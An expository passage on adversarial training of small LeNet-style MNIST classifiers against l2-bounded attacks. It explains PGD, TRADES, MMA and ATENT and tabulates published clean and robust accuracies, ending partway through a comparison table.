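# Adversarial training of small MNIST classifiers against ℓ2-bounded attacks, and its cost in clean accuracy

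## The digits, the network and the two accuracies

Adversarial training teaches an image classifier to withstand deliberate tampering. A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed list, which for handwritten digits runs from 0 to 9. Many classifiers that are accurate on ordinary images give wrong answers when someone alters the image slightly in a carefully chosen way. Such an altered image is called an adversarial example. In adversarial training, the developer generates these examples throughout training and adjusts the classifier until it labels them correctly. This makes the classifier harder to fool, but may also make it less accurate on unaltered digits.

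Much of the evidence on the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy comes from small neural networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes the parameters step by step to lower a loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels.

### The digits

MNIST holds 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each showing a single handwritten digit. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, assembled it from two collections of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST had intended one collection, written by Census Bureau employees, for training and the other, written by high-school students, for testing. The employees' digits were much cleaner, so any test result would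 have depended on which collection was used for training and which for testing. LeCun and colleagues therefore mixed them. They put the digits of 250 students into the training set and those of another 250 into the test set, then filled up both sets with digits from the employees. Half of the test images come from students and half from employees.

The NIST scans were pure black and white. LeCun and colleagues scaled each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, which produced some grey values, and placed it in a field of 28 by 28 pixels with its centre of mass in the middle. An MNIST image is therefore a list of 784 pixel values. Researchers who study adversarial examples scale these values from 0 (black, the background) to 1 (white, the stroke). Most pixels lie at or near 0 or 1 because the original scans were black and white.

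Reading these digits is easy by the standards of machine learning. In the 1998 comparison, a linear classifier, which adds up weighted pixel values, mislabelled 12% of the test digits. LeNet-5, the convolutional network that LeCun and colleagues proposed, mislabelled 0.95%. When they added distorted copies of the digits to the training set, it mislabelled 82 of the 10,000 test images. Some of those 82 are ambiguous, but a person can easily read several of them.

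### Two networks with one name

A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called kernels, over the image. Each kernel responds to one local pattern, such as an edge or the end of a stroke, wherever it occurs. The grid of its responses is called a feature map. Pooling layers shrink the maps by reducing each block of 2 by 2 values to one, so the exact position of a feature matters less. Fully connected layers turn the last maps into a score for each digit. Every unit in these layers receives every value from the layer before.

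LeNet-5 follows this plan with very few parameters. Its first convolution has six kernels of 5 by 5 weights, and its second produces 16 feature maps. The second pooling layer leaves 16 maps of 5 by 5 values, or 400 numbers, which feed a layer of 120 units and then one of 84. Unusually, the ten output units each compare the 84 values with a stylised 7 by 12 pixel drawing of one digit, which the designers drew by hand and did not train.

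The network used in the adversarial literature has the same outline as LeNet-5 but is far larger. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses two convolutional layers with 32 and 64 kernels, each followed by pooling, and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. The same layers appear under the name "LeNet5" in *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) and *Adversarially Robust Learning via Entropic Regularization* (Jagatap, Joshi and colleagues, 2020). Pooling in this version keeps the largest of four values, where LeNet-5 averaged them. Its units are ReLUs, which output zero for any negative sum and pass positive sums on unchanged, instead of applying LeNet-5's smooth S-shaped function.

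Neither of the two "LeNet5" layer lists gives a kernel size. The usual choice is 5 by 5. The notebook *MNIST deep*, which codes the same layers, uses it in both convolutions, with zero padding that preserves the image size. Pooling then reduces the image from 28 by 28 pixels to 14 by 14 and then to 7 by 7, so the 64 maps of 7 by 7 values give the first fully connected layer 3,136 inputs. With 5 by 5 kernels, the two networks compare as follows.

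| Layer | LeNet-5 (1998) | Later LeNet-style network |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 156 | 832 |
| First pooling | 12 | 0 |
| Second convolution | 1,516 | 51,264 |
| Second pooling | 32 | 0 |
| First fully connected layer | 48,120 | 3,212,288 |
| Second fully connected layer | 10,164 | 10,250 |
| **All trainable parameters** | **60,000** | **3,274,634** |

The 3,136 by 1,024 layer contains 98% of the later network's parameters. That network has about 55 parameters for each training image, compared with one for LeNet-5. It is still much smaller than current image classifiers and others of its own period. Jagatap and colleagues, for example, also trained a network of roughly 48 million parameters on small colour photographs.

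The name alone does not identify the network. Advertorch's *Attack, Defense, and BPDA*, a tutorial for a software library of attacks and defences, loads a "LeNet5" with 3 by 3 kernels, and the advertorch printout shows a first fully connected layer of 3,136 by 200. That network has about 648,000 parameters, a fifth of the number in the table. Kernel size affects the count much less than the size of the fully connected layer does. Using 3 by 3 kernels in the larger network would lower its total by only 1%.

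### What a budget allows

An attack on a digit adds a perturbation, a list of 784 pixel changes, one for each pixel. To keep the altered image close to the original, Mądry and colleagues fix in advance a set of perturbations that the attacker may use. The set is usually a ball: all perturbations whose size, by some measure, does not exceed a budget ε. Two measures are common. For a perturbation δ with pixel changes δ₁ to δ₇₈₄ they are

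- the ℓ2 norm, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ₇₈₄²), the ordinary length of the perturbation;
- the ℓ∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|, the greatest change made to any single pixel.

Changing k pixels by the same amount a gives an ℓ2 norm of a√k. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 2, the value that Jagatap and colleagues used on MNIST, can therefore change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly.

| Pixels changed | Largest equal change to each, at an ℓ2 budget of 2 |
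|---|---|
| 4 | 1 (black to white) |
| 16 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.2 |
| 400 | 0.1 |
| 784 (the whole image) | 0.07 |

Because the ℓ2 norm squares each pixel's change, the number of pixels an attacker can turn from black to white grows with the square of the budget. Ding and colleagues trained MNIST networks at ℓ2 budgets of 1, 2, 3 and 4, which allow one, four, nine and sixteen such pixels. Real attacks usually change some pixels more than others, concentrating on those that do most to raise the score of a wrong digit.

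LeCun and colleagues also tested a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a test digit according to the labels of the training images closest to it in ℓ2 distance (the ℓ2 norm of the difference between two images). It labelled 95% of the test digits correctly, so images that are close in ℓ2 distance mostly show the same digit. However, a change with an ℓ2 norm of 2 may look different depending on where in the image it falls.

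Mądry and colleagues worked with the ℓ∞ norm and a budget of 0.3. Such an attacker cannot turn a black pixel white, but may shift all 784 pixels by 0.3 at once. A perturbation that does so sits at a corner of the ℓ∞ ball, and its ℓ2 length is 0.3 × √784 = 0.3 × 28 = 8.4, more than four times an ℓ2 budget of 2. Neither ball contains the other, since the ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 2 may turn four pixels fully white and the ℓ∞ attacker may not. What holds in general, for images of this size, is

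‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ 28 × ‖δ‖∞.

A classifier that resists every ℓ2 perturbation of length 2 is therefore guaranteed to resist ℓ∞ perturbations only up to 2/28, or about 0.07. Results at "ε = 0.3" and "ε = 2" can't be compared without knowing which norm each one uses.

An attack budget can also be too large to be meaningful. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey, so that no classifier can identify the digit. This takes a perturbation of ℓ2 length at most 14. Digits become unreadable, or turn into other digits, well below that length.

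### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly after an attack within a stated budget. The same network can score very differently on the two. When Mądry and colleagues trained their network on unaltered digits, it reached a clean accuracy of 99.2%, but its robust accuracy was 6.4% against a simple one-step attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3.

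Clean and robust accuracy are both related to the distance from an image to the nearest point that the classifier labels wrongly. Ding and colleagues call this distance the image's margin, and it is zero for an image that the classifier already gets wrong. Against a perfect attacker, robust accuracy at budget ε would be the share of test images with a margin greater than ε. It would equal clean accuracy at a budget of zero, and could only fall or stay level as the budget grew. Adversarial training is meant to make this decline more gradual, but it may also lower clean accuracy.

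No perfect attack exists for networks of this size. A successful attack proves that the margin is no greater than the budget, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the margin is larger, because another attack might have succeeded. Robust accuracy measured by attack is therefore an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy, and stronger attacks give a tighter bound. Ding and colleagues counted an image as robust only if every attack in a large set failed on it. For the ℓ2 experiments on MNIST, they used 1,200 attacks per image, 50 from random starting points on each of 24 networks. They tested each network on the altered images made for the other 23 as well as its own.

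Clean accuracy is measured without an attack, but it still has sampling error. The 10,000 test images are a sample of all the digits that people might write, and another sample would give a slightly different result. For a true accuracy p and n test images, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.99 and n = 10,000, this is 0.1 percentage point, or ten images. LeCun and colleagues quoted the same uncertainty, about 0.1%, for the error rates in their 1998 comparison. Training on distorted digits lowered their error from 0.95% to 0.8%, a gain hardly larger than that uncertainty. Robust accuracies are less certain because they are further from 100%. Near 75%, the standard error is 0.43 point, or 43 images.

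A comparison of two networks on the same test set can be somewhat more precise, because both misread many of the same hard digits. Suppose one network misreads 95 images and the other 105, with 70 in common. The networks then differ on only 60 images, of which the first misreads 25 and the second 35. If the two were equally good, chance alone would produce a difference of about √60, or eight images, so a gap of ten is weak evidence that one is better. A gap of 50 images, or half a percentage point, would be hard to attribute to the choice of test images.

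Training starts from random parameters, so two runs with identical settings produce different networks, and a difference in accuracy could come partly from this. To check, Ding and colleagues trained networks with their own method twice at each setting, using different random starts. Many published figures for adversarial training on MNIST come from a single run, so a difference of one or two tenths of a percentage point between them is weak evidence that one method lowers clean accuracy more than another.

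The main question is how many more of the 10,000 unaltered test digits a LeNet-style network misclassifies after training against ℓ2 attacks with a budget of around 2, and how many more it classifies correctly under attack. Any loss of clean accuracy might come from the task itself, in which case no classifier could avoid it. It might also come from the training method, the size of the network, or a budget so large that some altered digits no longer clearly show their original label. The cause also affects how far results on handwritten digits apply to larger image classifiers and to language models.

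## How adversarial training against ℓ2 attacks works

Ordinary training lowers a network's average loss on the training images as they stand. Adversarial training lowers its average loss on altered copies of them, each the worst that the budget allows. For n training images xᵢ with labels yᵢ, and network parameters θ, the objective is

min_θ (1/n) Σᵢ max_{‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε} L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ).

The inner maximum is an attack that varies the perturbation δᵢ while the parameters stay fixed, and the outer minimum is training. L is usually the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct digit. If the worst loss on an image is below ln 2, or about 0.69, then p exceeds one half everywhere in the ball, so no perturbation within the budget can make the network misclassify the image. A low enough value of the objective would guarantee robustness on the training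 images, as Mądry and colleagues point out. In practice, nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of this size, and the guarantee would not extend to test images.

Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, derived this min-max objective from robust optimisation, which seeks solutions that still work when the data take their worst values within a stated range. Mądry and colleagues trace such problems back to Abraham Wald's work on statistical decisions in the 1930s and 1940s. Shaham and colleagues approximated the inner maximum with a single step. Near an image x, the loss is roughly L(x) + g·δ, where g is its gradient with respect to the pixels. Over the ℓ2 ball, this is largest at δ = εg/‖g‖₂. Their algorithm alters each image in a batch by its own δ, then takes one gradient descent step on the parameters using only the altered images.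 This needs two gradient computations per image instead of one, so they expected training to take twice as long.

Shaham and colleagues tested adversarial training on MNIST, using a network with convolutional layers of 32 and 64 kernels and a fully connected layer of 200 units. Ordinary training gave a clean accuracy of 99.09%. Retraining with ℓ2 steps gave 99.28%, a gain of only 19 images. The retrained network also correctly labelled 77% of 1,203 adversarial examples that had all fooled the original network, but this was an easy test because the examples had been built against the original network. When Shaham and colleagues attacked the retrained networks directly, they used a single ℓ∞ step.

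Training on single-step attacks works poorly at large budgets. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on one-step ℓ∞ attacks resisted those attacks but had no resistance to multi-step attacks. At small budgets, the loss is often close enough to linear that one step finds nearly the same perturbation as many steps.

### Updating the weights at the worst perturbation

For one image, write the worst-case loss as φ(θ) = max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y), and call the worst perturbation δ*. A small change in θ changes the loss at δ*, and it may also change which perturbation is worst. The second effect does not matter to first order, because δ* is already a maximum and a slight shift within the ball gains almost nothing. Danskin's theorem makes this exact. If δ* is unique and the gradient of L with respect to θ is continuous, then

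∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y).

The developer can therefore treat δ* as a constant and update the weights as if x + δ* were an ordinary training image.

For a linear classifier, the gradient of the worst-case loss can be computed directly. Let the label y be +1 or −1, the score w·x, and the loss −y(w·x). The worst perturbation of length ε is δ* = −εyw/‖w‖₂, so the worst-case loss is −y(w·x) + ε‖w‖₂, with gradient −yx + εw/‖w‖₂. Holding δ* fixed and differentiating the loss at x + δ* gives −y(x + δ*), which is the same vector. The gradient at the unaltered image is only −yx. The extra term, εw/‖w‖₂, shrinks the weights during training, which makes the score less sensitive to any perturbation.

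Two of the theorem's conditions fail for a LeNet-style network. With ReLUs and max pooling, the loss has no gradient at some points, though Mądry and colleagues argue that these points occupy so little of the space that training practically never lands on one. The second failure is more serious because a real attack finds a local maximum of the loss, which may not be the highest point in the ball. The theorem then holds only for a smaller region in which that local maximum is the highest point. The update lowers the loss at the perturbation the attack found, but another perturbation in the ball may have a higher loss.

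To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran attacks from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of images. The attacks ended at perturbations that were far apart but had very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. This suggests that one good local maximum is nearly as useful for training as another. The evidence is only indirect for ℓ2 attacks, since the experiments used ℓ∞ balls. They also acknowledge that following gradients might miss an isolated higher maximum.

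### One step of the attack

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single step with many shorter ones. Despite the name, the attack climbs the loss. In its ℓ2 form, one step of size α takes a perturbation δ to a new one as follows:

1. Compute the gradient at the current altered image: g = ∇ₓL(θ, x + δ, y).
2. Normalise it and step: u = δ + αg/‖g‖₂.
3. If u is longer than ε, rescale it to length ε: v = εu/‖u‖₂. Otherwise v = u.
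4. Clip every pixel of x + v to the range from 0 to 1, and subtract x to get the new perturbation.

Shaham and colleagues note that the direction of steepest ascent is the gradient itself under the ℓ2 norm, and the sign of the gradient under the ℓ∞ norm, which moves every pixel by the same amount. Normalising the gradient matters because it can be tiny. It follows from a formula by Ding and colleagues that the gradient of the cross-entropy contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct digit. If p is 99.9%, this factor is 0.001, and a fixed multiple of the raw gradient would hardly move the image. After normalisation, every step has length α before any rescaling or clipping.

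In a two-pixel example, the image has values 0.20 and 0.66, the budget is 0.5 and the step size is 0.25. Earlier steps have produced the perturbation (0.36, 0.32), where the gradient is (0.03, 0.04).

- The gradient has length 0.05, so the normalised gradient is (0.6, 0.8).
- A step of 0.25 adds (0.15, 0.20), which gives (0.51, 0.52).
- This has length √(0.51² + 0.52²) = 0.728, which is over the budget. Multiplying by 0.5/0.728 gives (0.350, 0.357).
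- The altered pixels would be 0.550 and 1.017. Clipping sets the second to 1, which leaves a perturbation of (0.350, 0.340) with length 0.488.

The change to the first pixel fell from 0.36 to 0.35 although the gradient pointed towards increasing it. Once the perturbation reaches the edge of the ball, changing one pixel more means changing another less, and the attack shifts the perturbation towards the pixels with the steepest gradient. If the gradient stayed the same and no pixel reached its limit, further steps would bring the perturbation closer to (0.3, 0.4), which points in the direction of the gradient.

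Clipping altered pixels to the range 0 to 1 never pushes a perturbation over its ℓ2 budget, because the original pixels are already in that range and clipping can only move the altered values closer to them. Clipping does limit attacks on MNIST, where most pixels are at or near 0 or 1. For example, an attacker can brighten a black pixel but cannot darken it.

During training, the attack starts from a random perturbation inside the ball so that it does not always follow the same path. Mądry and colleagues used one random start per image in each pass through the training set. They saw no benefit in using several starts per pass, because the next pass draws a new one anyway.

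### Steps, budgets and cost

A common setting on MNIST is 40 steps of size 0.25 with a budget of 2, which Jagatap and colleagues used to attack their trained networks. Eight steps in a straight line from the original image reach the edge of the ball, which leaves most of the 40 for moving along the edge.

Papers differ more in step size than in the number of steps or the budget. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) also trained on MNIST with 40 iterations and a budget of 2, while *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) used a budget of 1.5. Ding and colleagues trained with 40 steps of 2.5ε/40, or 0.125 at a budget of 2, so the total path is slightly longer than the ball's diameter. They tested with 100 steps of ε/4, or 0.5 at the same budget. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary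 Attack* (2019) compared six step sizes from ε down to ε/75, with 150 steps each, and found ε/4 best or close to best on every network tested. That comparison used networks that were already trained, so it doesn't settle which step size is best for training.

Each attack step requires one gradient with respect to the pixels, and the weight update requires one more, so training with a 40-step attack takes 41 gradient computations per image, compared with one for ordinary training. Ding and colleagues trained for 100,000 updates on batches of 50 images, about 91 passes through the 55,000 images left after they set aside 5,000 for monitoring. That makes 5 million gradient computations for ordinary training and 205 million for adversarial training.

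### Weighting clean and attacked images

The basic objective contains no separate term for unaltered images. The unaltered image is in the ball, so its loss can never exceed the worst-case loss, but training has no reason to make it much lower. A simple remedy is to make half of each batch clean and half attacked. On average this minimises

½ L(θ, x, y) + ½ max_{‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y).

Shaham and colleagues trace the mixed loss to Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, who weighted the clean term by α and the attacked term by 1 − α, and used a one-step ℓ∞ attack. If the developer attacks only half of the images in each batch, the average number of gradient computations per image falls from 41 to 21. The even split has no special justification. *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness* (2019) varied both the budget and a ratio that controls the influence of the attacked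 images, ran each of 50 settings ten times, and concluded that both need tuning for each case.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, propose a different second term. Their method, TRADES, starts from the fact that an image can fail under attack in only two ways. Either the classifier already mislabels it, or the classifier labels it correctly but it lies within ε of the decision boundary, where the label changes. So

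robust error = clean error + boundary error,

where an error is one minus the corresponding accuracy, and the boundary error is the gap between clean and robust accuracy. Gradient descent can't minimise these counts directly, because a tiny change in the parameters usually leaves every label as it was. TRADES therefore replaces each with a smooth function. With two classes, labels y of +1 or −1 and a score f(x) whose sign gives the predicted label, it minimises the average of

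φ(f(x)·y) + max_{‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ ε} φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ),

where φ is a decreasing function such as the logistic loss, φ(a) = ln(1 + e^(−a)). The first term is small when the clean score agrees with the label. The second is large when the score at the attacked image x′ disagrees with the score at x. A small λ magnifies the disagreement and a large λ mutes it. For more than two classes, Jagatap and colleagues describe the second term as a cross-entropy between the network's predictions for the clean and attacked images.

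The second term does not include the true label. If the network misreads a digit, minimising this disagreement term still pushes the network to give the same wrong answer throughout the ball, and only the clean term pushes it towards the right one. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for two classes, a closely related sum is an upper bound on how far the robust error exceeds the lowest possible clean error. The bound applies a further function to the clean term, but in practice they drop that function and use λ to compensate.

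The choice of loss determines which network is better. For example, suppose two networks score an image whose label is +1, and the attack lowers each score as far as the budget allows.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the clean image | 4 | 1 |
| Score on the attacked image | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| Adversarial training loss | 0.91 | **0.64** |
| Half-and-half loss | **0.47** | 0.48 |
| TRADES loss, λ = 1 | 1.80 | **0.96** |
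| TRADES loss, λ = 10 | **0.79** | 1.00 |

Network A classifies the clean image with much higher confidence than network B, but the attack changes A's label and not B's. B has the lower loss (in bold) under adversarial training and under TRADES with λ = 1, while A has the lower loss under the other two. Both networks label the clean image correctly, so choosing B would not reduce clean accuracy on this image. Clean accuracy falls on harder digits, where a weaker clean score can mean a wrong label.

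### Budgets above and below the margin

All of these losses use the same budget for every image, although some digits lie much closer to the decision boundary than others. Ding and colleagues show that the effect of a fixed budget on an image depends on whether the budget is smaller or larger than the image's margin. Their argument uses the score gap, which is the highest score of any wrong digit minus the score of the correct digit. The gap is negative where the classifier is correct, zero on the boundary and positive beyond it.

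If perturbations go in one direction only and the gap is 2t − 1 at distance t from the image, the boundary is at t = 0.5, so the margin is 0.5. With a budget of 1, the worst gap within reach is 1, at t = 1. If an update changes the gap to t − 0.3, the worst gap falls to 0.7. The network has improved by the measure of adversarial training, but the boundary has moved inwards, from 0.5 to 0.3. The point where the gap equals 1 has moved outwards, from t = 1 to t = 1.3, but it is on the wrong side of the boundary.

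With a budget of 0.25, which is below the margin, the worst gap an attack can reach is −0.5. Any update that lowers this value keeps the label correct for every perturbation within the budget and moves the point where the gap reaches −0.5 further out. The margin can still shrink, but not to 0.25 or less. For example, if an update changes the gap to 4t − 1.6, its value at 0.25 falls to −0.6 and the margin shrinks to 0.4. According to Ding and colleagues, training with a budget below the margin raises a lower bound on the margin, training with a budget above it raises an upper bound, and only a budget equal to the margin acts on the margin itself. For the cross-entropy loss, the result is approximate and applies only to budgets no larger than a slightly stricter version of the margin.

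At the start of training, most margins are close to zero, far below a budget of 2. Many still grow, but some do not. Ding and colleagues tracked the margins of 500 training images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, under ℓ2 training with a fixed budget of 2.5. By the end, 38% were still below 0.05, while others had grown past the budget. Raising the budget gradually from zero helps prevent margins from getting stuck near zero. On MNIST with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.45, training failed when they used the full budget from the start but succeeded when they raised it over the first 50 passes.

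Their own method, Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training, gives each image its own budget. It aims to minimise

Σ_{correct} max(0, d_max − d(x)) + β Σ_{wrong} L(θ, x, y),

where d(x) is the image's margin, d_max is a cap and β is a weight. A correctly labelled image adds to the loss until its margin reaches the cap, and a mislabelled image adds its ordinary loss. Danskin's theorem does not cover this objective directly, because the set of perturbations that cross the boundary changes with the parameters. Ding and colleagues prove instead that lowering the loss at the shortest successful perturbation, δ*, increases the margin. In the example above, where the gap rises by 2 per unit of distance, lowering it by 0.1 near the boundary moves the boundary out by 0.05.

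The loss they actually use depends on the state of each image:

| Image, at this point in training | Its loss |
|---|---|
| Mislabelled | L(x) |
| Correct, margin below the cap | ⅓ L(x) + ⅔ L(x + δ*) |
| Correct, margin at or above the cap | ⅓ L(x) |

To find δ*, the method runs PGD with the image's margin from the previous pass as the budget. It then searches along the resulting direction for the point where the label changes, halving the interval ten times. The MNIST experiments used ℓ2 caps of 2, 4 and 6. A cap can safely be larger than the budget of ordinary adversarial training because the method does not train the network to be correct at distances far beyond its current margin.

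Ding and colleagues added the clean term, which makes up a third of the loss, to help PGD find δ* rather than to preserve clean accuracy. Without it, the loss became so flat around each image that PGD had trouble. On CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ attacks, adding the clean term even lowered clean accuracy, from 86.1% to 84.4%, and raised average robust accuracy by a percentage point. They attribute this to a steeper loss allowing stronger attacks during training. The weight on a clean term therefore doesn't reliably predict how much clean accuracy a method will keep.

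### Averaging over high-loss points

Jagatap and colleagues replace the worst perturbation with an average. Their method, ATENT (Adversarial Training with ENTropy), minimises the expected loss over altered images x′ drawn with a probability density

p(x′) ∝ exp(L(θ, x′, y) − (γ/2)‖x′ − x‖₂²).

Points with a high loss are more likely, and points far from the original image are less likely. A very large γ keeps every sample at x, which brings back ordinary training. A smaller γ lets the samples spread further out. To draw samples, Jagatap and colleagues use Langevin dynamics, a noisy form of gradient ascent:

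x′_new = x′ + η[∇L(θ, x′, y) + γ(x − x′)] + noise.

This resembles a PGD step without normalisation or rescaling. The term γ(x − x′) replaces the hard boundary and pulls the sample back towards the original image, more strongly the further it has gone. Without the noise, the sample would stop moving away when the loss gradient has length γ‖x′ − x‖₂. On MNIST, γ = 0.05, so a sample settles at a distance of 2 only if the gradient there has length 0.1. Images on which the loss is steeper move further, so the length of the perturbation varies from image to image, as it does in MMA.

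On MNIST the sampler takes 40 steps of size η = 0.25, so it needs about as much compute as PGD training. At these settings it also behaves much like PGD. The noise has a scale of 0.001, which adds a random movement of length about 0.02 per step over all 784 pixels. The running average gives each new sample a weight of 0.9 and all earlier samples together a weight of 0.1, so the last two of the 40 samples have 99% of the total weight. Any difference in accuracy between ATENT and PGD training on MNIST is therefore more likely to come from the soft pull and the varying perturbation lengths than from averaging over many points.

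## What training experiments on MNIST found

Two groups of researchers trained LeNet-style networks on MNIST at several ℓ2 budgets. Both used the larger, later version of the network and attacked each trained network with PGD at its training budget. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* reports results at budgets of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The developers of MMA, the method that gives each image its own budget, report results at 1, 2, 3 and 4. They also trained ordinary and fixed-budget networks for comparison.

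| ℓ2 budget | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Extra clean digits misread, of 10,000 | Robust accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training | Robust points gained per clean point lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.31% | 99.41% | −10 | 94.67% | 97.70% | no loss |
| 1 | 99.21% | 99.30% | −9 | 86.61% | 95.06% | no loss |
| 1.5 | 99.31% | 99.24% | 7 | 56.42% | 88.59% | 460 |
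| 2 | 99.21% | 98.76% | 45 | 22.78% | 72.70% | 111 |
| 2.5 | 99.31% | 97.79% | 152 | 46.36% | 63.73% | 11 |
| 3 | 99.21% | 97.14% | 207 | 0.59% | 38.93% | 19 |
| 4 | 99.21% | 93.41% | 580 | 0.00% | 12.18% | 2 |

Up to a budget of 1.5, adversarial training hardly changes clean accuracy. The differences of seven to ten images could be due to chance, so the ratio of 460, which is based on seven digits, means little. At a budget of 2, the adversarially trained network misreads 45 more digits than the ordinary one. At 2.5 it misreads 152 more, raising the number of errors from 69 to 221, and at larger budgets clean accuracy falls quickly.

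The gain in robust accuracy is largest at a budget of 2, where the adversarially trained network labels about 5,000 more attacked digits correctly than the ordinary network. At smaller budgets the ordinary network withstands many attacks, and at larger ones both networks fail on most images. An ordinary network should not do better at a budget of 2.5 than at 2, so the 46% in the row for 2.5 probably reflects a weaker attack, which makes the ratio of 11 unreliable.

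Whether a trade is worth making depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose an attacker alters a share q of all inputs, always using the full budget, and every error costs the same. The adversarially trained network then makes fewer errors overall if

q > loss / (loss + gain),

where the loss is in clean accuracy and the gain in robust accuracy. At a budget of 2 this share is 0.45/(0.45 + 49.92), or 0.9% of inputs. It rises to 5% at a budget of 3 and to 32% at a budget of 4.

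The 45-digit loss at a budget of 2 comes from a single run of each network. The MMA developers ran their own method twice at each of six settings, which gives some idea of the variation between runs. The two networks in a pair differed by up to 29 in the number of clean digits they classified correctly. Their robust accuracy differed by up to 1.1 points at a budget of 2 and up to 2.4 points at a budget of 3. The 45-digit loss is therefore larger than the variation between runs, though not by much, while the losses at budgets of 2.5 and above are far larger. The developers also kept the version of each network that had the largest average margin on 5,000 held-out images, which favours robustness and may have caused a few more errors on clean digits.

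### Ways of keeping more clean accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* also reports half-and-half training, in which half of each batch stays clean, at the same three budgets.

| ℓ2 budget | Clean, half-and-half | Clean, all attacked | Robust, half-and-half | Robust, all attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.35% | 99.41% | 97.60% | 97.70% |
| 1.5 | 99.29% | 99.24% | 87.71% | 88.59% |
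| 2.5 | 99.12% | 97.79% | 60.27% | 63.73% |

At a budget of 2.5, a classifier trained on half-clean, half-attacked batches misclassifies 19 more clean digits than an ordinarily trained one, compared with 152 more when the whole batch is attacked. Half-and-half training still achieves 80% of the gain in robust accuracy, or 73 points for each point of clean accuracy lost. Attacking the other half of the batch as well raises robust accuracy by another 3.5 points but lowers clean accuracy by 1.3 points, a gain of less than 3 points for each point lost.

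Raising the attack budget gradually from zero over the first 50 passes through the training data has a smaller effect. The MMA paper also tried this, and tested every network at several budgets, not only the one used in training. A digit counts as robust in these tests only if the network classified it correctly under all 1,200 attacks. The MMA figures are averages of two runs.

| Training | Clean | Robust at 2 | Robust at 3 |
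|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.2% | 22.8% | 0.6% |
| Fixed budget of 2 | 98.8% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| Raised gradually to 2 | 99.1% | 69.3% | 10.0% |
| Fixed budget of 3 | 97.1% | 71.0% | 38.9% |
| Raised gradually to 3 | 97.5% | 71.9% | 36.8% |
| Fixed budget of 4 | 93.4% | 66.3% | 43.4% |
| Raised gradually to 4 | 93.7% | 67.2% | 43.7% |
| MMA, cap of 2 | 99.3% | 68.3% | 7.2% |
| MMA, cap of 4 | 98.8% | 73.9% | 38.6% |
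| MMA, cap of 6 | 98.4% | 73.1% | 38.7% |

At a budget of 2, a network trained with a gradually increasing budget classifies 33 more clean digits correctly than one trained with a fixed budget, but 337 fewer attacked digits. At a budget of 3, it classifies 38 more clean digits correctly and 213 fewer attacked ones. Gradually increasing the budget mostly makes the network slightly more accurate on clean digits and slightly less robust, much as a smaller fixed budget would.

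For ℓ∞ attacks, most of the loss in clean accuracy came from a poor start to training. The MMA developers' network reached a clean accuracy of 96.64% when trained with a fixed ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, but 98.98% when the budget was raised gradually to 0.4. Its robust accuracy also rose slightly, from 77.5% to 79.0%. For ℓ2 attacks at a budget of 3, a better start removed less than a fifth of the loss in clean accuracy, so that loss must have some other main cause.

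MMA does better than either schedule. With a cap of 4, it matches the clean accuracy of fixed training at 2, but correctly classifies 38.6% of digits under attack at a budget of 3, compared with 14.2% for fixed training at 2. Fixed training at 3 reaches the same robust accuracy as MMA but misclassifies about 160 more clean digits. More than three quarters of the 207 extra errors from fixed training at 3 are therefore due to the training method, and a network of the same size can avoid them. The likely reason is that MMA does not require a margin of 3 for digits that cannot reach it.

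MMA doesn't fully remove the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Raising its cap from 4 to 6 causes about 35 more clean digits to be misclassified, with no measurable gain in accuracy against attacks with a budget of 3. Only the networks trained at a budget of 4 exceed 39% against those attacks. They are five points more accurate there, but their clean accuracy is more than five points lower.

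Training at a budget far above the one of interest also reduces accuracy. A network trained at 4 is six points less accurate at a budget of 2 than one trained at 2, and it is less accurate on clean digits. The developers' best result at a budget of 2 came from a larger network of similar shape, which another group had trained on examples from a minimum-norm attack. Its robust accuracy was 77.7% and its clean accuracy was 99.0%. Because both the size and the training method differ, the comparison can't show which of them helped.

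### Four methods at a budget of 2

Jagatap and colleagues compared four kinds of adversarial training on MNIST at a budget of 2. They attacked with 40 steps of PGD from ten random starting points.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Extra clean digits misread | Robust points gained per clean point lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.38% | 19.40% | – | – |
| PGD | 98.76% | 72.94% | 62 | 86 |
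| TRADES | 97.54% | 76.08% | 184 | 31 |
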